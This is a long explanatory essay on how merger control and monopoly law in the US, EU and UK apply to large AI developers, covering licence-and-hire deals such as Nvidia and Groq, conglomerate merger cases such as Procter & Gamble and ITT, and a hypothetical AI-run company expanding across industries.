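A company that sells computing could buy the whole of another corporation for $2 billion. It could instead pay $400 million for a fifth of the voting shares, while the target agrees to buy $1.6 billion of computing from it over several years. Or it could pay $2 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the target's software and hire the target's founders and most of its engineers.

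| Form of the deal | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | Must file and wait | No filing, because the target's EU sales are too low | No duty to file, but the CMA may review | No filing, because neither firm has enough sales there |
| 20% stake and computing contract | Must file and wait | No filing, for the same reason and because the stake alone gives no control | No duty to file, but the CMA may review if there is material influence | No filing |
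| Non-exclusive licence and hiring | No filing, unless the parties chose this form to avoid one | No filing, because the target's EU sales are too low | No duty to file, but the CMA may review if the staff and technology amount to a business | No filing |

The outright purchase is well above the American threshold of $535.5 million. Germany might also require clearance if the target has substantial operations there. If the target had EU sales of €300 million instead of €60 million, the purchase could not close without the Commission's clearance.

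The minority stake also needs an American filing, because the Act covers voting shares whether or not they bring control. The $400 million price falls between the two thresholds, and both companies are large enough for a filing to be required at that price. The computing contract does not count towards the value, because a customer that agrees to buy a service is not selling shares or assets. The law exempts stakes of up to 10% bought solely as an investment, but this stake is too large to qualify. The exemption is narrow even for smaller stakes. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, paid $985,320 to settle a complaint that he had bought Wells Fargo shares without filing while intending to influence the bank's decisions.

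The target's legal form can matter more than the deal's value. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), acquiring an interest in a partnership or other non-corporate business requires a filing only if the interest confers control. If the train-software firm were a limited liability company, the example company could buy a fifth of it without notifying the agencies.

In Britain, the 20% stake is below the level at which the CMA usually presumes material influence. The stake and the computing contract together could still amount to material influence, especially if the target could not easily move its work to another supplier. In the EU, a supply contract creates control only in unusual cases, so the stake would probably need no filing even if the target's European sales were much higher.

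The licence-and-hire deal is the only one of the three that may need no American filing. The Act applies to purchases of shares and assets. Employees are neither, but a licence can be an asset. In the FTC's view, taking an exclusive patent licence is essentially the same as buying the patent, because nobody else, including the owner, may then use it commercially. The FTC wrote detailed rules on this only for the pharmaceutical industry, but exclusive licences in other industries may also need a filing. If the owner keeps the right to use the invention or license it to others, the licence is not exclusive. The example company could therefore license the target's software and hire the people who knew how to improve it without a filing, provided the target remained free to license the software to anyone.

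### Microsoft, Amazon and the control test

Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions have applied these tests to eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies and found that nearly all of them fall outside merger law, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026).

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property and for years was its only supplier of computing. The CMA reviewed the relationship and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

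Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can normally review a deal that gives one company material influence over another. But the CMA thought that Microsoft had already acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, long before the review began. A new merger situation would have required Microsoft to move from material influence to actual control. The CMA found that this had not happened, so it had no power to examine whether the partnership harmed competition.

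OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft. It had raised money from other investors, including Thrive Capital, and obtained a bank credit facility. Microsoft had also given up being its exclusive computing supplier in return for a right of first refusal, which allowed OpenAI to build capacity with SoftBank and Oracle. Vaithyanathan points out that authorities generally welcome a wider choice of suppliers, and that in this case it also kept the deal out of merger control.

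Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their relationship in October 2025. Afterward Microsoft held about 27% of the new OpenAI Group, counting securities that could later become shares, and it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Vaithyanathan sees this as continued dependence in a different form, but the two changes have opposite effects on Microsoft's influence. Its ownership stake became clearer, while it lost a hold over OpenAI's most important input. In Britain, a 27% stake would ordinarily suggest material influence, which the CMA had already found, but would not by itself show control.

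A growing firm could avoid review by gaining material influence over a start-up that is still too small to meet any size test. The firm's influence can then deepen for years without creating new grounds for review, as long as it stops short of control. The CMA accepted that there is no "bright line" between material influence and control.

The CMA decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the minimum, then £70 million, and the companies' combined share of supply was also too low. It therefore did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. A similar investment today would probably meet the size tests because Anthropic has grown so much, but the authority would be reviewing a relationship that is already several years old.

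### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly for the use of its models, and hired most of its staff. Inflection stayed in business as a separate company. The FTC opened an investigation into whether the companies had structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust review. Four authorities outside the United States looked at the deal, and all thought it could amount to a merger, but they reached different results.

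The CMA decided that the staff, together with their know-how and the licence, formed a business that had passed to Microsoft. It reviewed the deal and cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the hiring a merger in principle, but Inflection had too little activity in Germany for the office to have jurisdiction.

The European Commission took a similar view of the deal's substance, because Inflection's position in the market had moved to Microsoft. But Inflection's sales were too low for the deal to require EU notification. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that national authorities may not refer deals they have no power to review themselves, and the Commission closed the matter.

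Article 88(7) of Brazil's competition law allows the country's competition authority, CADE, to call in deals that companies need not notify. CADE used this power to order a review of an arrangement that did not meet its sales thresholds, because it considered the arrangement economically much like an ordinary acquisition.

These cases suggest that size thresholds are often a bigger obstacle than the definition of "merger". Three European authorities were willing to treat a licence and a hiring campaign as a purchase, but only the CMA had the jurisdiction to go further. A licence and a few hires can together count as a merger if they transfer the start-up's business to the buyer, though neither would count alone. This qualifies the argument in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that such a deal does not obviously count as a merger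 in the EU.

### Nvidia and Groq

The largest licence-and-hire deal so far is between two American companies, Nvidia and Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference (running AI models after training). On December 24, 2025, they announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. A March 19 letter to Nvidia from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Warren's office, 2026) puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Bloomberg reported that the companies did not file the deal for merger review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

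It followed a series of similar deals. In a February 4 letter to the heads of both antitrust agencies (Senator Warren's office, 2026), senators listed several, including Google's $2.4 billion arrangement with the coding start-up Windsurf, Amazon's arrangement with Adept, and Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI for more than $14 billion. After that purchase, Scale AI's chief executive joined Meta. Google, which had been Scale AI's largest customer, then cut ties with it. The senators asked the agencies to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said in January that the agency would examine such deals.

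In their March letter, Warren and Blumenthal argued that Nvidia had effectively acquired Groq. Other companies may still license Groq's designs, but the people most able to improve them now work for Nvidia. Nvidia already dominated the market for high-end data-centre graphics processors, and in March it announced an inference processor that uses Groq's technology. The senators also cited reports that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips until the deal ended its talks with Groq.

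Nvidia called the deal an example of the "American system working as designed to promote innovation". The legal defence is that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists and can sell to others, and engineers are free to change jobs. Groq's investors and staff gained from a sale of technology that a long merger review might have prevented. Start-ups may find it easier to raise money if investors can expect such an exit.

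The DOJ is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a New York Times report relayed by Reuters in September 2026. The investigation began soon after the announcement, and the DOJ has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

The DOJ could invoke an anti-avoidance rule, which requires the agencies to disregard any device "employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to judge a deal by its substance. The DOJ would need evidence of that purpose, and Nvidia could answer that it wanted the engineers and the designs but had no use for the rest of Groq. The price somewhat supports the government's case, because Nvidia paid well over twice investors' last valuation of the whole company, which seems a lot for technology that its rivals may also license. But the price could also reflect how much Nvidia valued the staff, or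 getting the technology a year earlier.

Even a win on this point might change little. At the 2025 rate, a year of penalties for failing to file would come to about 0.1% of the $20 billion deal. The Next Web describes an order to unwind the deal as unlikely.

The DOJ could also challenge the deal as harmful to competition, whether or not Nvidia should have reported it. The FTC noted in 2013 that its rules on patent licences do not limit the much broader meaning of "asset" elsewhere in merger law. But only two of the agencies' 18 merger enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 concerned unreported deals.

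Nvidia has used a similar structure with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people. This structure would appeal to the example company because it could quickly take over the technology and staff of a dozen firms, finishing within weeks, while the agencies were still deciding whether the first deal had needed a filing.

### Would a wider test catch too much?

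One remedy would be to require firms to notify the authorities whenever they gain substantial influence over another company, whether through shares, contracts or hiring. Vaithyanathan acknowledges that such a test would also catch ordinary investment. A venture capital fund with a board seat influences a start-up, and so does a bank that attaches conditions to a loan. If each had to notify the authorities and wait, young companies would get their money later and some might not get it at all.

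American experience suggests that the burden need not be heavy. Of the 1,944 filings in fiscal 2025 that could have led to a second request, 406 were for voting shares below the 50% threshold. The agencies issued a second request in one of those cases. For the rest, the burden was mostly a fee, some paperwork and a wait of up to a month. But if the agencies almost never investigate minority stakes in depth, requiring investors to report many more of them might produce little except paperwork. The agencies may also be missing harmful stakes because the form includes too little about the contracts that go with them.

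A discretionary power like Brazil's avoids much of the filing burden, because an authority can call in an unusual deal without making every investor file. But officials must hear about the deal and understand its importance in time. Nvidia and Groq announced their deal publicly, and it was large enough to make the news. A developer that licensed a small firm's software and hired eight of its engineers might attract no attention, even if it made a similar deal every week.

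## When a merger can be blocked, and mergers between unrelated industries

An authority that learns of a deal in time still needs legal grounds to stop it. In the United States, these come from Section 7 of the Clayton Act, codified as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024). It forbids an acquisition if, in some "line of commerce" somewhere in the country, the likely effect is a substantial loss of competition or a step towards monopoly. For a firm that expands across industries, "line of commerce" matters more than the words about competition and monopoly, which Dai and Shah discussed. Courts take the phrase to mean a relevant market, so anyone challenging a merger must name a product and a place in which competition would suffer, and cannot rely on the merged company's size alone.

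A merger of two giant companies can be illegal because of one small product that both sell. The companies usually sell off that product and go ahead with the rest of the merger.

### What the authority has to prove

In an American court, the agency, state or private party that wants to stop a merger has the burden of proof. Judges usually work in three steps. If the plaintiff shows that the merger would make a concentrated market considerably more concentrated, the judge presumes harm. The companies then try to rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that new competitors could easily enter. If they succeed, the plaintiff has to provide further evidence. The presumption helps plaintiffs because they can establish it largely from sales figures, whereas other proof of harm involves predicting how companies and their customers will behave.

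The European Commission may prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. It can do so without going to court, but the companies can appeal. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that the Commission must show that harm is more likely than not. Britain's CMA looks for a "substantial lessening of competition". All three tests concern competition in particular markets, and none limits how much of an economy one company may own.

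### Two mergers in numbers

Suppose five firms share a market, with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares: 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined 25% share adds 625 to the index instead of 225 + 100, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. The rise always equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 15 × 10.

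Under their December 2023 guidelines, the two American agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The merger in the example easily meets both conditions, but it would only just have met those in the 2010 guidelines, which required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) lists the lower threshold among the most significant changes.

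The guidelines state the agencies' policy but do not bind judges, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, kept them after the administration that wrote them left office because he wanted stability between administrations, and the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division agreed, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers in particular, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*. They were still in use in June, when the trade association ACT criticised them in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026).

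Suppose two firms like those in Dai's argument plan to merge. One sells 70% of a country's electricity and the other sells 70% of its groceries, and in each market three rivals have 10% each. Both markets have an HHI of 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, nearly three times the threshold. The merger would not change either HHI. In electricity, for example, the grocer's share is zero, so the rise is 2 × 70 × 0 = 0. The presumption depends on a rise in HHI, so it cannot apply here, however large the two firms are.

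Dai suspected a gap of this kind, and the presumption does have one. But a plaintiff may still win by proving in some other way that competition would suffer in one of the two markets.

### Congress's worry and the test it wrote

Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply to such a merger. The history of Section 7 gives this some support. Congress rewrote the section in 1950 "to limit future increases in the level of economic concentration" caused by mergers, according to the Senate committee report, *S. Rep. 81-1775* (1950). The old version covered only purchases of shares, and companies had avoided it by buying assets. It also included a test based on competition between the buyer and the target. Congress dropped that test, which extended the law to mergers between firms that do not compete with each other.

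But the same committee expected the bill to achieve its purpose by stopping acquisitions that lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. MacIntyre (1968), a serving FTC commissioner, pointed out in the speech *Conglomerate Mergers* that this remedy did not entirely fit what legislators had feared. They were worried that a few holding companies would come to dominate the whole economy, but they wrote a test about individual markets.

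For some years the courts nevertheless applied the section to mergers between firms in different lines of business. In the leading case, Procter & Gamble bought Clorox in 1957. Procter sold over half of the packaged detergent in the United States, and Clorox sold 48.8% of the household liquid bleach. Procter made no bleach, so the purchase did not change the HHI of the bleach market. The FTC ordered Procter to give up Clorox. An appeals court called the FTC's reasoning "treacherous conjecture", but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Procter & Gamble Co.* (1967).

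The Court gave two reasons. All liquid bleach is chemically identical, so companies compete through advertising. In 1957 Clorox spent about $3.7 million on advertising, while Procter, the country's largest advertiser, spent more than $80 million and received large discounts. The Court expected that newcomers would hesitate to compete with Procter and that small producers would become more cautious. As evidence that entry had become harder, it cited the experience of a rival called Purex, which tested a new bleach in Erie, Pennsylvania, and took a third of the market in five months. Clorox, by then owned by Procter, responded with lower prices, cheap ironing-board covers and television advertisements.

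The other reason was that Procter might have started selling bleach itself. Its staff had studied the idea and recommended buying Clorox instead. As long as Procter might enter the market, Clorox had a reason to keep its prices down, and the purchase removed that reason.

The Court also refused to count cost savings in the merger's favour. Dai's argument for merging monopolies depends on such savings, so under this ruling the example company could not defend an otherwise illegal merger by showing that it made the economy more efficient. Later courts have been more willing to consider evidence of savings, but they have very rarely allowed an otherwise illegal merger because of savings alone.

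Procter's purchase of Clorox is still much less extreme than Dai's case. Detergent and bleach share customers, shops and advertising methods, so the Court declined to call the deal a conglomerate merger. It reserved the term "pure conglomerate merger" for firms with no economic relationship.

### ITT and the answer to Shah

The Justice Department soon tried to stop mergers much closer to that description. In 1968 International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) was the eleventh-largest industrial company in the United States, with revenue of just over $4 billion. It owned the country's largest baker and largest homebuilder, Sheraton hotels and Avis car rental. In 1969 it set out to buy Hartford Fire Insurance; Canteen, which ran vending machines and workplace canteens; and Grinnell, the largest maker of automatic sprinklers. Together the three had revenue of about $1.6 billion. The attorney general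 had said the government would oppose any merger among the 200 largest manufacturers, and it sued over all three purchases.

According to White (1971), *Conglomerate Mergers and the I.T.T. Consent Decrees*, the government's main argument was reciprocity, in which a company buys from its own customers. A supplier that wanted to keep ITT as a customer might feel obliged to insure its factory with Hartford and install Grinnell's sprinklers, even if a rival's were better. The government also argued that ITT and Hartford were potential competitors, because both were looking for new industries to enter. Finally, it argued that mergers of this kind were concentrating the whole economy, which would harm competition in many markets it did not name.

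The judges rejected all of these arguments. ITT had a policy against reciprocity and ran its divisions as separate profit centres, so a manager had little reason to win business for another division. The government could not name any industry that both ITT and Hartford would probably have entered. On economy-wide concentration, the judge in the Grinnell case refused to admit the testimony of the government's economist, and the government's lawyer conceded that no court had ever accepted the argument. The judge held that the plaintiff must show harm in a specific market, and that only Congress could adopt a different standard.

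That is the nearest thing in American law to an answer to Shah's question, and it suggests that the spirit of the law is not enough. However, the ruling on Grinnell came from a trial court, and the Supreme Court never reviewed it. White thought the government might have won in the Supreme Court, because concentration in one industry can harm another. For example, a concentrated steel industry can raise carmakers' costs. But proving that effect would mean proving harm in the car market, so even on White's reading the plaintiff would have to identify the market that suffers. Congress considered a limit on size itself in 1979 but did not pass it.

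The Supreme Court did not hear the cases because ITT settled. ITT had won two of them at trial, and in the third the judge had refused to delay the purchase, yet in September 1971 it agreed to sell Canteen and Grinnell's fire-protection business. It also had to sell either Hartford or Avis, the homebuilder and two life insurers. ITT kept Hartford, but in return it could no longer buy a leading company unless it first showed a court that the purchase would not lessen competition. The government had negotiated something close to a prior-approval requirement for one firm, although no statute gave it the power to impose one.

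The example company would have trouble repeating ITT's defence against reciprocity. Dai expects such firms on the grounds that copies of one AI would coordinate where human managers do not. An AI that did the purchasing for the bank, the railway and the shops would immediately identify which food manufacturers also needed loans or freight. The company could forbid the system to use this knowledge, but it could hardly claim that its divisions did not know about one another's customers.

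### The retreat from conglomerate cases

American courts and agencies became more sceptical of challenges to mergers between companies that did not compete during the 1970s. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed a large Seattle bank to buy one in Spokane. The government had argued that the buyer would otherwise have opened in Spokane itself, but state law left it no realistic way to do so. Economists and judges of the Chicago School, which favoured less intervention, also argued that a large buyer often makes a business cheaper to run, which benefits customers even if rivals dislike it. On that view, Procter's advertising discounts, which had counted against the Clorox deal, were a reason to allow it. The Justice Department's 1982 guidelines concentrated on mergers between competitors and left only narrow grounds for opposing others.

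The European Commission was slower to change. In October 2000 General Electric (GE), which made jet engines and leased aircraft, agreed to buy Honeywell for more than $40 billion. Honeywell made avionics (the electronic systems in a cockpit) and other aircraft equipment. The Justice Department accepted the merger once the companies agreed to a few changes, chiefly selling Honeywell's helicopter-engine business. The Commission blocked it in July 2001 because it expected GE to sell engines and avionics together at a discount, and to use its leasing business to favour aircraft with Honeywell equipment.

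Such a discount could hurt a rival. Suppose an airline can buy an engine for $10 million and avionics for $2 million, and GE offers the two together for $11.5 million. A company that makes only avionics must now charge no more than $1.5 million to keep the customer. If its costs are $1.7 million, it loses the sale. The airline has saved $500,000, so only the rival is worse off at this point. Airlines are harmed only if enough rivals leave the market and GE then raises its prices. The Commission had to predict all of this before the merger.

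In December 2005 an EU court found that the Commission had not adequately supported the prediction, because it had shown that the merged company could sell its products this way but not that it probably would. The court upheld the prohibition only because GE and Honeywell also competed directly in several markets, including engines for corporate jets. Earlier that year the EU's highest court had ruled on the carton company Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel, a maker of bottling machines. It held that the Commission needs especially convincing evidence to block a conglomerate merger, because the predicted harm is far in the future and depends on many steps.

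The Commission still pursues these cases. In 2023 it stopped the hotel-reservation company Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli, because it thought selling flights would strengthen Booking's dominance in hotels. Booking challenged the decision in court. The Commission is also rewriting its merger guidelines and expects to finish by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

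### Arguments an authority could still use

Suppose the example company buys a large bank instead of founding one. An authority could argue, as the FTC did about Procter, that the purchase removes a likely new competitor. It would need to show that banking in the area is already concentrated, that the company could realistically have entered and probably would have, and that its entry would have made banks compete noticeably harder. The evidence usually comes from the buyer's own plans. The FTC used this argument in 2022 against Meta's purchase of Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. The judge accepted the theory but was not persuaded that Meta would have built such an app itself, and the deal went ahead.

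Advanced AI would make it easier to argue that a buyer could have entered the market on its own, but perhaps harder to prove that the merger would reduce competition. A developer whose system can do most cognitive work could plausibly enter almost any industry. But ITT won partly because it searched for new businesses so widely that it was unlikely to enter any particular one, and the same would be true of a general-purpose AI developer. And if five developers have equally good systems, four likely entrants remain after one buys the bank. The loss of a potential competitor matters most when a single developer is far ahead, which is also when a merger would be most worrying for other reasons.

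An authority could also argue that the company would bundle its products, as GE was expected to do. The authority would have to show that many customers buy both products, that the company would profit from selling them together, and that rivals could not make a similar offer and would lose enough business to matter. In 2023 the FTC sued to stop the drug company Amgen from buying Horizon for $27.8 billion. It feared that Amgen would offer insurers rebates on its best-selling drugs if they favoured two Horizon drugs that had no competitors. Amgen settled the case by promising not to offer such rebates, and bought Horizon. The example company might make a similar promise about AI and freight, and somebody would then have to check that it complied.

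The third possibility is that a merger entrenches a dominant position, making an already powerful firm harder to challenge. The 2023 guidelines revived this argument, which American courts had seldom relied on since the 1970s. The authority has to prove that the firm is dominant in some market and explain how the purchase protects it. This would be straightforward to explain if the example company sold 70% of the AI that banks use to assess loans and then bought the only supplier of the credit records needed to train such systems. It would be much harder to explain how buying a chain of grocery shops protects a position in AI. The authority would probably not persuade a modern judge just by showing that the owner is rich, even though Procter's wealth carried great weight in 1967.

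Dai's electricity and grocery companies are more closely related than they first appear, because grocers need electricity. Dai argues that the gain from merging comes from selling electricity to the company's own shops at cost. The other grocers, with 30% of the market, also buy electricity, so an authority could argue that the merged company would charge them more or serve them worse, which would be harm in a specific market. Such cases are hard to win. The Justice Department made a similar claim about AT&T's purchase of the television company Time Warner and lost in 2018. Still, the savings Dai describes arise when the two businesses trade with each other, and that trade gives an authority some basis for a challenge. An authority would have very little basis for challenging a merger between a bank and a toy factory, but those companies would also gain little from merging.

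### Federal court only

The DOJ has always had to persuade a federal judge to stop a merger. The FTC could instead try the case before its own administrative judge and have its commissioners decide the appeal, while a federal court only paused the deal. In 2026 the FTC switched to challenging mergers only in federal court. The FTC's Ferguson warned companies that fighting the change risks making "your life more difficult", according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

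The FTC's internal route could be very slow. Procter bought Clorox in 1957, the FTC's examiner held two rounds of hearings, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 1967. Companies also objected that the FTC acted as both prosecutor and judge. But the route suited unusual arguments, because in the Clorox case the commissioners made the findings and the Supreme Court asked only whether the evidence supported them. Under the new policy a trial judge will make the findings from the start, as trial judges did when the government lost to ITT. This probably makes conglomerate mergers a little harder to challenge.

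The change matters much less when the two companies compete, because their combined market share can be enough for a judge to understand the case. The FTC is in Manhattan federal court fighting the $725 million purchase of Liquid Nails by Henkel, which makes Loctite glue. It told the judge that the merged company would have 80% of retail sales of construction adhesives, according to Law360's *$725M Liquid Nails Deal Would Harm Market, FTC Tells Judge*.

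States brought more merger cases of their own in the first half of 2026. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that attorneys general challenged Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, a rival broadcaster, and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery. These were also mergers within one industry. A state that sued over a conglomerate merger under Section 7 would likewise have to name a market.

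### SpaceX, xAI, Cursor and Mesh

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026 is a current example of expansion across industries. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, while xAI develops the Grok models and had earlier merged with the social network X. Elon Musk ran both companies. American filing rules exempt transfers between companies that one person already controls, so whether SpaceX had to notify the agencies depended on Musk's voting power in each. Merging two companies under the same control also removes little competition, because they had little reason to compete beforehand.

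SpaceX then bought Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. In April, it had disclosed an option to buy the company, and it signed a binding agreement on June 16, days after its shares began trading. The all-share deal valued Anysphere at $60 billion and required regulatory approval, according to Dina's (2026) *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. SatNews published *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) on August 13, and the merger took effect the next day, according to Nordqvist's (2026) *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

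The deal closed 59 days after the signing. That is long enough for an ordinary 30-day waiting period but short for an in-depth investigation, which commonly takes many months. The agencies probably decided they did not need one, unless SpaceX had used the April option to file early.

They could have looked into whether the deal would reduce competition, since both companies worked on AI for programmers and were at least potential competitors. Cursor had also built much of its business on other developers' models, and a new owner with its own model might treat those developers less well. But the case for allowing the deal was respectable. Grok lagged behind the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, especially at writing code, and Dina describes the purchase as an attempt to catch up. A merger that strengthens the fourth-placed firm may increase competition among the leaders. The $60 billion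 price has no bearing on this. Henkel's deal for a glue brand ran into far more trouble at about an eightieth of the price.

The FTC also ended the waiting period early for Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, according to *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh Optical Technologies* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three former SpaceX engineers had founded Mesh a year earlier to make optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that computers in a data centre can exchange data through glass fibre. Mesh would supply Musk's data centres, so the concern would be that other data centres lose access to its products. But Mesh was a new start-up that had raised $50 million in February, so it is unlikely to have had many customers who could lose access.

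The 2023 guidelines allow the agencies to examine a series of acquisitions together when a company follows a pattern of buying. This provision is mainly meant for firms that buy one competitor after another, such as a clinic owner that buys most of the doctors' practices in a city, where each purchase adds to the firm's share of the same market. Musk's three deals in 2026 concerned AI models, coding software and optical hardware, and there may be no single market in which all three add to his companies' share.

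## Growth without acquisitions and the law of monopoly

Merger control applies only when a firm takes over something that belonged to another firm. SpaceX expanded in coding tools by buying Cursor, so it had to seek regulatory clearance. If its engineers had written a rival tool instead, SpaceX would have had nothing to file, however many programmers switched to that tool. The example company may need licences to found a bank or run freight trains, but it does not need a competition authority's consent to enter those businesses or to open grocery shops.

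Competition law is meant to make firms fight for customers. If a grocer needed permission to cut prices or open another shop, its rivals would oppose the application and shoppers would pay more. The authorities could safely let firms grow this way without approval while the difficulty of managing large firms slowed their growth, but advanced AI may remove that limit.

### When American law treats growth as monopolisation

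Grinnell, the sprinkler maker that ITT later tried to buy, also controlled 87% of the market for alarm services that monitor buildings from a central station. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff alleging monopolisation must show that a firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it wilfully acquired or maintained that power. The Court distinguished wilful conduct from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", so a firm can have a monopoly without committing the offence.

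American judges came closest to condemning growth itself in the Alcoa case of 1945. Alcoa made over 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* recounts the government's charge that Alcoa bought more bauxite and water power than it needed, to deprive rivals of them. Judge Learned Hand held Alcoa liable without relying on that charge. He objected that Alcoa kept "doubling and redoubling its capacity" before others could enter, so every newcomer faced a company already equipped to meet new demand. But he also wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins", and later courts have given that remark more weight.

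In 1980 the FTC dismissed a complaint that resembled the one against Alcoa. DuPont had found a cheaper way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, and was building enough capacity to capture most of the growth in demand. The commissioners accepted the expansion as a legitimate use of DuPont's lower costs. An AI-run company that could undercut every rival would defend its growth on the same grounds.

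In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court went further, holding that merely having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful and calling it "an important element of the free-market system". It reasoned that the prospect of high profits, at least for a while, encourages firms to take risks and innovate. So a company could in principle win every customer in a market and charge whatever they would pay, as long as it had not bought its competitors or shut them out.

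### A fifth of the economy without a monopoly

Suppose the company's bank, shops and freight service do well, and it starts businesses in other industries the same way until it makes 20% of the sales in every relevant market. If it adds as much value per dollar of sales as its rivals do, it produces a fifth of economic output. A fifth of world GDP would be $22 trillion, more than thirty times Walmart's revenue.

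American courts typically require a share of at least 60% before they find monopoly power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Hand thought 33% was certainly too little. A monopolisation suit against the example company would therefore fail on the first element, monopoly power, in every market, and would still fail if the company had 30% of every market. The Sherman Act also forbids attempts to monopolise, but these require a dangerous probability of success, which a court would be unlikely to find at a 20% share.

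A plaintiff can also prove monopoly power directly, by showing that a firm charges well above the competitive price. A firm with a fifth of the market can rarely keep its prices that high for long, because its customers can go elsewhere. However, a company with 20% of the national market could still have local monopolies. If it ran the only freight trains on a route that grain farmers depend on, a court might treat that route as a separate market.

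Customers could suffer even if no company had monopoly power. Suppose five conglomerates each have 20% of every market. If one starts a price war in groceries, it can expect the others to retaliate in banking, so all five may decide not to compete aggressively. American law forbids them to agree on this, but it allows each to make that decision independently.

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that the largest technology firms draw their power from an ecosystem of linked markets, which reinforce one another through shared data and users. If they are right, measuring each market separately will understate such a firm's power. But the companies they describe dominate several of their markets, so existing law can reach them in those markets. The law is much less able to constrain a firm that is large in all its markets without dominating any of them.

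### Special duties in Europe

EU law forbids firms to abuse a dominant position. Dominance means enough power to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. The EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more, and findings below 40% are rare. Since a 1983 case about Michelin's rebates to tyre dealers, they have held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to impair the competition that remains. This bars it from using some rebates and supply terms that smaller firms may use.

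Dominance itself is lawful, so the example company could still found its bank without consent. But EU law, unlike *Trinko*, treats unfairly high prices as a possible abuse. Authorities seldom bring such cases, because they would have to decide what price is fair. The maximum fine for an abuse is the same as for closing a merger without the Commission's clearance.

The two systems differ most over a firm that uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another. In the United States, a plaintiff must show that the firm has monopolised the second market or probably will. In the EU, dominance in the first market can be enough. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service above competing ones in its search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google was dominant in search, and the Commission did not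 have to show that it also dominated price comparison.

The example company's main legal risk in Europe would therefore come from its original business. With 20% of banking, it would have few special duties as a bank, but if it dominated AI models, it could break the law through the way it used them to help the bank.

### Conduct that would expose the company

Suppose the company now supplies 70% of the AI models that businesses buy, while its bank, shops and freight service have 20% of their markets. Five kinds of conduct would put it at risk under monopoly law.

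| Conduct | What a plaintiff must show in the United States | Main difference in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing rivals access to its models | Monopoly power, past dealings with the rival, continued sales to similar customers, and a loss of profit that only a plan to exclude rivals can explain | The authority must usually show that rivals cannot do without the product, but need not prove a loss of profit |
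| Tying, or selling one product only to customers who take another | Two separate products, power over the first, pressure to take both, and an effect on a substantial amount of trade in the second | The firm must be dominant in the first product, and the tie must be capable of excluding rivals |
| Exclusive contracts | Contracts that in practice close a substantial part of the market to rivals, often 40% or more | The contracts must be capable of excluding equally efficient rivals |
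| Favouring its own businesses | No separate offence, so the conduct must fit another claim | Can be an abuse in itself if it departs from normal competition and may exclude rivals |
| Pricing below cost | A price below the firm's own costs and a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later | The authority need not prove that the firm could recover its losses |

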